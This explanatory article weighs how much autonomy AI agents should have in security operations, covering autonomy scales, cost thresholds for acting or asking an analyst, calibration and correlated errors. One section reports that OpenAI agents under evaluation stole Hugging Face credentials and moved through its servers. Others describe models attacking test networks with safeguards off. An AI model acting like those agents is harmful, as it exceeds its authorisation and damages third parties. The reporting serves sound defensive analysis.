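# How much autonomy AI agents should have in cybersecurity decisions

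## What does it mean for an AI agent to make a security decision?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors the computer systems of an organisation, such as a bank or hospital, judges alerts, and responds to attacks. These teams now use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Software companies sell the models as assistants that answer analysts' questions, and increasingly as agents that investigate alerts and act on the results. It is an open question how much of this work an agent should do without a person's agreement, and the answer may vary by decision.

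The work usually starts with an alert. Suppose an employee's account logs in from Lisbon at 9:05 and from Singapore at 9:50. Nobody travels that far in 45 minutes, so a monitoring tool flags the account. An analyst then does alert triage, which means deciding whether the alert is a real attack, a harmless event or something to investigate further. The Singapore login may well be harmless, because a virtual private network (VPN) can route a user's traffic through another country and make someone in Lisbon appear to be in Singapore. If it is instead a thief with a stolen password, the next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a computer or locking an account.

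*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes how SOCs divide this work into four tiers. Tier 1 analysts monitor and triage alerts. Tier 2 analysts investigate and contain threats, Tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders that no alert has caught, and Tier 4 staff handle policy and the worst crises. The problem is the volume of alerts. In one survey cited in the paper, SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Many alerts are false positives, harmless events treated as attacks, but the share is uncertain because the paper gives figures of up to 80%, 90% and up to 99% in different places.

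A language model by itself produces text. If an analyst pastes the two login records into it, it may answer that the password looks stolen and recommend locking the account, but the account stays open until the analyst acts. An agent is a large language model that chooses and uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. With access to the login records, the staff directory and the account controls, it can look up whether the employee uses a VPN, check whether the device in Singapore has connected before, and lock the account. The model may be identical in both cases, but the SOC has given the agent more access, so its mistakes can alter a live system before an analyst has a chance to catch them.

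A SOC can place its people in one of three positions around such an agent. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, so the account stays open until an analyst approves the lock. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. The lock takes effect at once, and the analyst sees it and can release it. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts without live supervision, and people at most audit its actions afterwards, for example by reading about the lock in a monthly review.

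### Automation and autonomy

Software can act without human approval even if it doesn't use a language model. For example, a SOC can write a rule that locks any account seen in two distant countries within an hour, without an analyst reviewing each lock. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) follows robotics in calling this automation, where a system executes predefined tasks without human intervention. It reserves "autonomy" for systems that perceive their environment, reason about uncertainty and adapt to situations their designers never programmed. An old web scanner is automated because it crawls a site and flags whatever matches a list of known flaws, whereas an agent can choose which parts of the site look promising to attack, write an attack, run it and interpret the outcome.

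Product claims blur this because "autonomous" can mean either that a system adapts or that nobody supervises it. The two-country rule runs unsupervised but does not adapt, so it locks out an employee whose VPN has just switched on. A capable agent can adapt a good deal yet never act alone, if its owner insists on approving every lock. Mayoral-Vilches worries that buyers will hear "autonomous", assume the system adapts, and remove the supervisor from what is really a set of fixed rules. That is risky because attackers look for situations the rules do not cover.

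Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. XBOW topped a leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people who report flaws. XBOW's makers advertised a "fully autonomous" tester that "requires no human input", but they acknowledged that their own security team reviewed its roughly 1,060 findings before submission. Mayoral-Vilches takes the review as a sign that the system needed a human safeguard. His evidence doesn't fully support this, because the makers attributed the review to HackerOne's policy on automated tools, and he does not report how many findings the reviewers rejected. If they rejected very few, the review was closer to a formality. Still, the process that topped the leaderboard included human input, contrary to the advertising.

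To replace such slogans, he sorts tools into six levels adapted from the self-driving car scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | Name | What the system does itself | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing | None in practice: even a terminal is a tool |
| 1 | Manual tools | Executes the commands that a person chooses | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Suggests a plan, which a person carries out | PentestGPT |
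| 3 | Semi-automated | Plans, scans for flaws and exploits them in well-defined scenarios | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Also applies or suggests countermeasures, with a person overseeing | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | All of this in all conditions, with no human intervention | None |

In June 2025, Mayoral-Vilches placed existing "autonomous" penetration testers, including XBOW, at Levels 3 to 4. He called Level 5 aspirational and thought it might stay theoretical. His assessment covers the tools of that date and does not establish a lasting limit on what agents can do. He also has a stake in the ranking, because he works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, the only tool in his Level 4 row. He assigns levels by the functions each tool covers and did not compare the tools on a common test.

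Levels 4 and 5 cover the same four functions but differ in the range of conditions and in human oversight. Mayoral-Vilches rules out Level 5 if a person can veto the system at any point, even in a later review. Even an agent that never made a mistake would fall short of Level 5 as long as its owner kept a stop button. The lower levels therefore mostly track what a tool can do, while Level 5 depends partly on what its owner permits, and a SOC that keeps the stop button does not make its agent less capable.

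### A scale for defenders, with formulas

That table covers the steps of a penetration test (planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating), so a SOC cannot apply it directly to its own work. Mohsin and colleagues, who also start from the SAE scale, propose five levels for defenders and assign each level a range of values for an autonomy score, A, between 0 and 1.

At Level 0 (A about 0), analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1 (0.2 to 0.4), software scores alerts and recommends actions, but an analyst must approve any containment, including account locks. At Level 2 (0.4 to 0.6), the software prepares the response and starts routine steps, but waits for confirmation before it touches a critical server or a privileged account. At Level 3 (0.7 to 0.8), it deletes phishing emails, blocks hostile addresses and isolates infected computers by itself, and involves an analyst when a case is uncertain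 or new. At Level 4 (0.9 to 1.0), it handles everything from threat hunting to recovery, while people set policy and audit. Mohsin and colleagues label Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop", although analysts who only supervise are on the loop. They also class Level 2 as on the loop, even though some actions there need an analyst's approval.

Three formulas tie the scale together. The first defines trust, T:

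T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

E stands for how well the system explains itself, P for its past performance and U for its uncertainty. The three α weights add up to 1. Trust then enters the formula for autonomy, along with the complexity of the task, C, and its risk, R:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Human involvement, H, is whatever remains:

H = 1 − A

All the quantities and the five λ weights run from 0 to 1. It is sensible that a riskier or more complex task lowers autonomy and a better record raises it. But Mohsin and colleagues give no values for the weights and report no data used to estimate them. They also don't explain how a SOC would measure an alert's complexity or risk.

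The choice of weights alone can change how much autonomy the formula gives the agent. For the Lisbon and Singapore logins, suppose, for illustration, that C is 0.4, R is 0.6 and T is 0.5. With both λ weights at 0.5, A is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, which is Level 3, so the agent locks the account while an analyst watches. With both weights at 1, A is 1 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.5, which is Level 2, so the agent has to ask first. The alert and the trust are the same in both cases, and the article gives no reason to prefer either pair of weights.

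The formulas give worse results at the extremes. If both λ weights are 1, a task of maximum complexity and risk with zero trust gives A = −1, which is off the scale. The weights therefore need to add up to no more than 1, a condition the article does not state. If trust is 1, autonomy is 1 for even the most dangerous task. With equal α weights, an agent that explains itself perfectly and shows no uncertainty gets a trust score of 0.67 even if it has been wrong every time. The ranges for the levels also leave gaps, so an A of 0.65 or 0.85 belongs to no level. A SOC should treat the formulas as a list of things to consider before delegating a task, and should not use them to calculate an agent's permissions.

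### Is human control what automation leaves over?

The third formula is the simplest and the most questionable. Mohsin and colleagues introduce it by saying that human involvement "tends to decrease" as autonomy rises, but the formula treats this tendency as a fixed rule.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the idea that more automation means less human control. He traces it to a list of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human". He makes the same criticism of the SAE driving levels, from which both security scales derive. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and argues that a good design can score high on both.

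Shneiderman gives the example of the pump that delivers morphine to a patient after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A pump that sets the dose from body sensors has more automation, but gives no say to the patient, the only person who knows how much it hurts. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control with little automation, apart from a lockout against overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose, and lets a hospital control centre watch hundreds of pumps. The equation H = 1 − A fits neither the plain drip, where both quantities are low, nor the last pump, where both are high.

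The same holds in a SOC. Suppose two agents lock accounts without asking. For the first, the analysts have listed the accounts it must never lock, see the evidence for each lock as it happens, and can release an account with a click. The second keeps no record that anyone reads. Both agents make the same share of the decisions, so they have the same A and, by the formula, the same H, even though the analysts have more control over the first.

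Mohsin and colleagues tried their framework with CyberAlly, a language-model agent that defended a simulated port in war games. As analysts came to trust the agent, they gave it more autonomy, letting it isolate computers and block internet addresses. They kept the power to overrule it and reversed blocks that it should not have made.

Mohsin and colleagues define H as "the degree of human control", and Shneiderman's objection to the formula succeeds under that definition. If H instead meant the share of decisions that people make themselves, the formula would be true by definition and useful for planning staff time.

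His argument is limited because it rests on examples rather than experiments, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. He also grants that some tasks, such as those done by airbags and pacemakers, leave no time for human intervention and need careful design and extensive testing beforehand. A release button does not guarantee control either, since he concedes that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates his framework, says only that designers should "often" pursue both, and that over-automation and over-control bring different risks.

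### One login, four functions

To show where control sits in a decision, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each can be automated to a different degree, so a SOC can automate all of its information gathering and still have people carry out every action. Shneiderman thinks this only refines the older scale of automation levels, with full automation still at the top, but the division doesn't require a SOC to move up that scale.

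For the Lisbon and Singapore logins, gathering means pulling the login records, the device history and the account's activity after 9:50. Analysis means working out whether a VPN or a thief better explains the logins. In the table, "judges" covers both the analysis and the decision. The levels come from Mohsin and colleagues and are applied here to this alert.

| Level | Who gathers evidence | Who judges | Who locks the account | Human position |
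|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | Does all the work |
| 1 | Software flags and scores the alert; analyst investigates | Analyst, with a recommendation from the software | Analyst | In the loop |
| 2 | Agent | Agent proposes; analyst confirms or rejects | Agent, after approval | In the loop |
| 3 | Agent | Agent, or analyst if the case is unclear or critical | Agent; analyst can reverse it | On the loop |
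| 4 | Agent | Agent | Agent; people audit later | Out of the loop |

The analyst's job changes more between Levels 1 and 2 than the table shows. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Here, the analyst still makes the final decision, but now checks evidence that an agent has collected instead of collecting it. If the agent never looked at the device history, the analyst may approve the lock without noticing that the history is missing.

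If nobody responds, the account stays open at Level 2 and is locked at Level 3. The Level 2 default avoids locking out an employee who is using a VPN, but it also lets a thief keep using the account. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, the comparable step is between Levels 3 and 4 if locking the account counts as mitigation, because his Level 3 tools leave mitigation to people.

A SOC can give an agent different levels of autonomy for different decisions. Level 2, as Mohsin and colleagues describe it, already requires confirmation for actions on privileged accounts. The same agent could lock a sales assistant's account by itself but ask before locking a server administrator's account, where a mistaken lock might stop other people's work and a missed thief could do far more damage. The SOC has to set the level for each decision according to the harm each kind of mistake would do.

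## What do a wrong action, a missed attack and a human review cost?

The harm an agent does by mistake depends first on the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. Its agent catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless alerts. On average, it flags 9.5 attacks and about 200 harmless alerts, so under 5% of its flags are real attacks. If the agent locked an account for every flag, it would lock out about 21 legitimate users for every attacker.

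*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to software that watches for break-ins. The fallacy is to ignore how common something is when judging what a test result means. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Missing intrusions lowers this share far less. At the lower false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still be right in 58% of its alarms.

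Axelsson's figures are assumptions about raw log records, whereas a SOC agent usually sees alerts that other tools have already filtered. But in practice, attacks can be just as rare among alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that base rate, fewer than one in 200 of the example agent's flags would be real.

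A SOC that overestimates its base rate of attacks will let an agent act on weak evidence. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) models the attack on the casino company MGM Resorts and starts from a 2% chance that an attack is under way. A single alert raises the chance to 37.9%, above the 21.9% threshold for an automated response. If the starting chance is 0.1%, the same alert raises it only to about 3%, which is too low to trigger the response.

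A flag that is probably wrong can still deserve attention. In the first example, 0.1% of all alerts are attacks, compared with 4.5% of the alerts the agent flags and about one in 20,000 of those it doesn't. Whether 4.5% is enough to justify locking an account depends on how much harm would come from locking out a legitimate user and from missing an attack.

### A rule with three choices

An agent can lock the account, dismiss the alert or ask an analyst. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a machine that may decline to classify a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, with a penalty of 1 for every error and c for every refusal. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, "no" if it is below c, and declines in between. If c is 0.2,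 it answers only when one of the two answers has a probability above 80%.

In a SOC, the two kinds of error have very different costs, and delay has a cost too. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack. F is the cost of disrupting legitimate activity, M the cost of a missed attack, r the cost of a review, and D the loss while a real attack waits for that review. The expected cost of each choice is then:

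Act alone: (1 − p)F

Dismiss: pM

Ask: r + pD

Acting costs something only if the alert was harmless, and dismissing it only if it was real. Asking always costs the analyst's time, plus the damage done during the wait if the attack is real. Asking is cheaper than dismissing when r + pD is less than pM, and acting is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)F is less than r + pD. Solving each for p gives two limits:

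Dismiss if p is below r / (M − D)

Act alone if p is above (F − r) / (F + D)

The agent should ask for human review between the two limits. If F = M = 1, D = 0 and r = c, the limits are the same as Chow's, c and 1 − c.

The rule assumes that p is accurate, that the reviewer is always right, and that the action stops the attack completely and immediately. It also assumes that the SOC knows the four costs, that an analyst is always free, and that alerts are independent of one another.

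For a sales assistant's account, illustrative values are $500 for F, $50,000 for M, $25 for r and $2,000 for D. The lower limit is then 25 / 48,000, or about 0.05%, and the upper limit is 475 / 2,500, or 19%. The flagged alerts above have a 4.5% probability of being attacks. At that probability, dismissing an alert costs $2,250 on average, locking the account about $478 and asking $115, so the agent should ask.

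The same values give the cost of handling the whole batch of 10,000 alerts in four different ways. Dismissing everything costs $500,000, since all ten attacks succeed. Sending everything to analysts costs $270,000, nearly all of it for reviews. Letting the agent lock all 209 flagged accounts and dismiss the rest costs about $125,000. If analysts instead review the 209 and the agent dismisses the rest, the cost is about $49,000. Half of that comes from attacks the agent misses, an average of one in every two batches.

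If the agent can't ask a human, it should lock the account whenever p exceeds F / (F + M), which is about 1% here. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a threshold of this form to decide which alerts to escalate. For this account, the option to ask is therefore useful mostly when p is between 1% and 19%, where a $25 review replaces a lock that would probably be a mistake.

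Suppose the alert concerns a production server, a machine that customers depend on, and isolating it by mistake costs $100,000. The upper limit rises to 99,975 / 102,000, or about 98%. An agent that is 90% sure of an attack should therefore ask before isolating the server, but it should isolate the sales assistant's laptop without asking if doing so by mistake also costs $500.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

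Human reviewers miss some attacks. If they miss one in ten, asking for a review costs an extra 0.1pM, and the upper limit becomes (F − r) / (F + D + 0.1M). For the sales account, the upper limit falls from 19% to about 6% because a review, like a dismissal, can now miss an attack, while the lower limit barely changes.

| Case | Dismiss below | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|
| Sales account, perfect reviewer | 0.05% | 19% |
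| Sales account, reviewer misses one attack in ten | 0.06% | 6% |
| Sales account, perfect reviewer, waiting costs $20,000 | 0.08% | 2% |
| Production server, perfect reviewer | 0.05% | 98% |
| Production server, reviewer misses one attack in ten | 0.06% | 93% |

The third row shows why the speed of attacks matters. If an intruder can do ten times as much damage before an analyst answers, the agent should lock the account once the probability of an intrusion reaches about 2%. As long as wrongly shutting down the server costs $100,000, the changes to the reviewer and a longer wait barely affect the case for asking an analyst first.

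Reviewers can also approve an action they should refuse. If they wrongly approve one in 100 requests to isolate a production server over a harmless alert, these mistakes add an average of $1,000 to the cost of each review, forty times the cost of the analyst's time.

At the 19% limit, four out of five locks are mistakes. The rule allows this because a lockout costs a hundredth as much as a missed attack. Practitioners tend to be stricter. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the software company Dariel, told IT-Online that a company's leadership might accept "one or two percent" of automatic actions being false positives that someone reverses by hand. One reason for a stricter limit is that F may rise above $500. Employees whose accounts keep locking will look for ways around the agent, or press the company to switch it off. Axelsson made a similar point about alarms, citing research in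 power stations and mills which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on p being calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts an agent scores at 90% turn out to be attacks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. For the production server, an agent that reports 99% should act, since acting costs $1,000 on average and asking costs about $2,000. But if only 70% of such alerts are attacks, acting costs $30,000 on average and asking costs about $1,400.

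Gaps of that size do occur. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reported 90% to 100% confidence on questions about common misconceptions, though a single agent answered only about 70% correctly. A larger model working on security alerts could be better or worse calibrated, so a SOC has to measure calibration on its own alerts.

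Chowdhury and Tanvir tried to show the harm from poor calibration by replaying a public set of network traffic. A policy that trusted raw scores and escalated only when they exceeded 70% missed more attacks than one that used calibrated scores and a 9% threshold. However, they simulated the analysts with fixed rules, and a 9% threshold will catch more attacks than a 70% one with almost any scores. Their result supports setting the threshold by cost more than it supports calibration.

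A new kind of attack is even harder to handle, because the agent may give it a confident but meaningless score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a case could belong to either class, from novelty, where it resembles nothing the model has learned. The three-way rule handles only ambiguity. *Agentic SABRE* (2026), a design for detecting ransomware, adds a second test by letting the agent contain a threat by itself only if the estimated risk is very high and the uncertainty of that estimate is low. This helps if the uncertainty measure works on unfamiliar attacks.

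The cost of a review also varies. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large technology company whose analysts could tolerate ten false positives a day. When the company had ten times as many machines, the share of attacks found within that limit halved. Once analysts are fully occupied, another review costs more than $25 because it displaces a different alert, which might be the real attack.

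Having a model remove alerts from the queue would ease this pressure, but it can lose more to missed attacks than it saves in reviews. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it saw and also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks. Even at the lower rate, applying it to the 209 flagged alerts would save about $4,600 in reviews and lose about $141,000 to missed attacks. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, claims that SOCs lose money "not from missed attacks, but from wasted human attention". That fits a SOC whose analysts read every alert, but it can mislead one that already filters them.

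### One error on 8.5 million computers

The rule also treats each alert separately, although copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops, and on any day its agent has a 1% chance of wrongly isolating each one. If the errors are independent, the agent wrongly isolates about 50 laptops a day. If they all come from one flaw, it isolates all 5,000 on about one day in 100 and none on the other days. The average is the same, but a help desk that can restore 50 laptops in an afternoon would need much longer to restore 5,000.

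Adding copies of the same model as checkers does little to prevent this. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of identical agents, which made ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. The correlation fell to 0.40 across four model families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found less benefit from mixing models, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Neither experiment used security alerts, so it is uncertain how much a second developer's model would help a SOC.

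A single error in widely deployed security software can do widespread damage. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose software runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and attributed the wide impact to the many critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run.

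The CrowdStrike outage is relevant because an AI agent with control over thousands of machines could spread an error in the same way. It isn't evidence of how often agents err, because no AI agent made the decision behind it. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that "AI was not responsible for making any decision in that process", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

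CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update whose patterns for spotting a type of attack could use 21 inputs, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier tests and releases had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The new update required a specific value, so the software tried to read one from beyond the end of its data. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this crashed the whole computer.

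An automated checker should have stopped the file, but it also assumed 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the update partly because it trusted the checker and earlier releases had worked. Those releases had run under easier conditions that didn't expose the flaw. A SOC runs the same risk when it widens an agent's permissions because the agent has performed well so far.

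Meyers told Congress that the update went to all customers in one session. CrowdStrike has since moved to staged releases, which start with a small group and continue only if nothing fails. If a first stage had reached 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. A SOC can limit an agent similarly by capping how many machines it may isolate before someone checks the results.

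The outage also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an action is reversible. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed, so Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to come back online. An agent that isolates a server could cause a similar problem if the command to reconnect it has to travel over the connection the agent has just cut.

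Some actions cannot be undone, such as wiping a disk that has no backup. An average for F can hide a small chance of a loss that the organisation would not survive. *SENTINEL-RL* blocks irreversible actions until a person approves them and requires the agent to write a rollback script for every action it proposes. The script is useful, but CrowdStrike could also withdraw its file, and that did not restore the machines that had already crashed. A SOC therefore needs to test whether a rollback restores the service as well as the setting.

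Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the decision. ABC News, in *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage*, reported that the outage grounded flights and took television broadcasts off air. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) reported effects on hospitals across the United States. The three-way rule counts such losses only if whoever sets F includes them. Suppose an outside security provider runs the agent, and a wrongful shutdown would cost the provider $500 to fix but cost its client $100,000. If the provider counted only its own costs in F, it would let the agent shut down the server at a 19% chance of attack, although the client's costs would require a 98% chance.

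## Do attacks now move too fast for human approval?

Asking an analyst first is worthwhile only if the analyst answers before the damage is done. Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes to get from an employee's laptop to the company's file server. If the analyst takes twenty minutes to approve isolating the laptop, the intruder will already have reached the server.

Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues that security teams designed their procedures for human attackers and so assumed they would have time to validate an alert, escalate it and decide. If an AI system can find a flaw, exploit it and spread through the network without pausing, "that delay becomes the weakness". In *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, Velisaris compares the security operations centre (SOC) he wants to a commercial airliner, which machines fly while pilots intervene in limited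 situations. In Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), the company's chief executive, Endika Gil-Uriarte, calls defence at machine speed the "only way" to fight attackers who move that fast.

Many people who make this argument work for companies that sell AI agents for defence. Velisaris works for IBM, which offers ATOM, a system of agents that investigates alerts and chooses responses. Alias Robotics, the maker of CAI, claims that AI defence cut attackers' success rate from 100% to 0% in simulations. But the 100% seems to come from networks with no active defence. The comparison shows that defending a network helps, but it is weak evidence that an agent does better than analysts or fixed rules.

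The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no product to sell, has reached a similar view. It plans a "Cyber Shield" in which agents would eventually detect and contain breaches across government and other organisations. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the owners of each system would authorise the agents to make changes in real time.

### How quickly intruders spread

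Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. It called the average 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes.

CrowdStrike drew these figures from its own threat hunters and analysts. Its announcement gives neither the number of intrusions nor the spread around the average, so it is unclear how many attackers move within, say, five minutes. The times are also measured from when the intruder gets in, but an analyst can't approve anything until there is an alert. Nobody can review a case within 27 seconds. In the average case, if detection takes ten minutes, 19 minutes remain, which is enough for one decision if someone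 is at the desk but probably not if the SOC has to wake someone up.

Another figure, 22 seconds, measures how quickly criminals who specialise in breaking in hand their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The intruders need not have reached a second machine by then. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations.

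Mandiant estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation is now −7 days, meaning that, on average, exploitation comes first. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could have lowered that mean considerably. CrowdStrike reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, presumably counting only vulnerabilities it saw exploited. Neither figure shows that human approval was too slow, because a SOC can't approve a patch that doesn't exist. But detection and containment become more important, since patching can't stop these attacks.

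Mandiant's data also contain the best evidence against the argument from speed. Median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage and North Korean workers hired under false identities, it was 122 days. When a SOC takes two weeks to notice an intruder, another ten minutes for approval hardly matters. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". His data predate the models of 2026, though, which are much better at attacking networks.

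### AI attackers without an opponent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

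The network had no active defenders. AISI didn't penalize the models for setting off alerts, and it gave them access to the network at the start. The results therefore show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network by itself. They don't show whether a SOC would have noticed at step 3, or whether locking one account at step 5 would have ended the attack. AISI gave no running times in either report, so the results also don't show how fast the attacks were.

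AISI did give times for a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The machines ran automated protection, but neither people nor AI responded to the attack.

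Fifteen hours is long enough for an analyst to approve many actions if an alert comes early. But much of that time was spent working out how to break the network's defences, and an attacker who already has a working method might need far less. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest that models have improved more at breaking in than at hiding. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 52% on evasion, compared with 85% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

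The low price of these attacks may strain human approval more than their speed does. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so 100 runs at that price would cost $16,800. A SOC that can review one attack in time may not be able to review 100 at once. Safeguards on commercial models hinder attacks on this scale, but perhaps only temporarily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download and run trailed the leading ones by four to seven months.

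### The defence of Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents under evaluation stole credentials from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and moved through several groups of its internal servers over a weekend. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI admitted its models were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a language model triaged the company's security data, and how the connections between several signals revealed a break-in. Staff then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

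The staff had first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. A SOC that lets an agent act alone has to plan for blocked requests too, since a provider's filter could stop the agent during an attack when no analyst is ready to take over.

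Hugging Face credits AI with detecting and analyzing the attack but does not report that an agent carried out any of the response. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, revoked credentials, brought in outside specialists and informed law enforcement. It thanked staff who had "responded around the clock".

Hugging Face gives no times for the first access, the first alert or the containment, so we can't tell from this case whether waiting for people made the damage worse. But even after an attack by AI agents, the company tried to reduce delay partly by reaching people sooner. It changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

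### Which parts of a response are urgent?

The case for speed is strongest for containment, because once an agent locks a stolen account, the thief can do less and analysts have time to think.

The agent could therefore lock the account first and ask immediately afterwards, an option the three-way rule left out. Suppose an analyst reviews each lock within fifteen minutes, so a mistaken lock costs $50 instead of $500. With the earlier values for a sales assistant's account and a 4.5% chance of an attack, locking first costs about $73 on average, compared with $115 for asking first. Isolating a production server for fifteen minutes, however, might cost $10,000. Isolating it first would then cost about $9,600 on average, so the agent should still ask first. Both results assume that the action stops the attack at once.

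Diagnosis is less urgent. An agent should read logs as fast as it can, because reading them changes nothing, but an analyst can take time to check its explanation before accepting it, while the account is locked.

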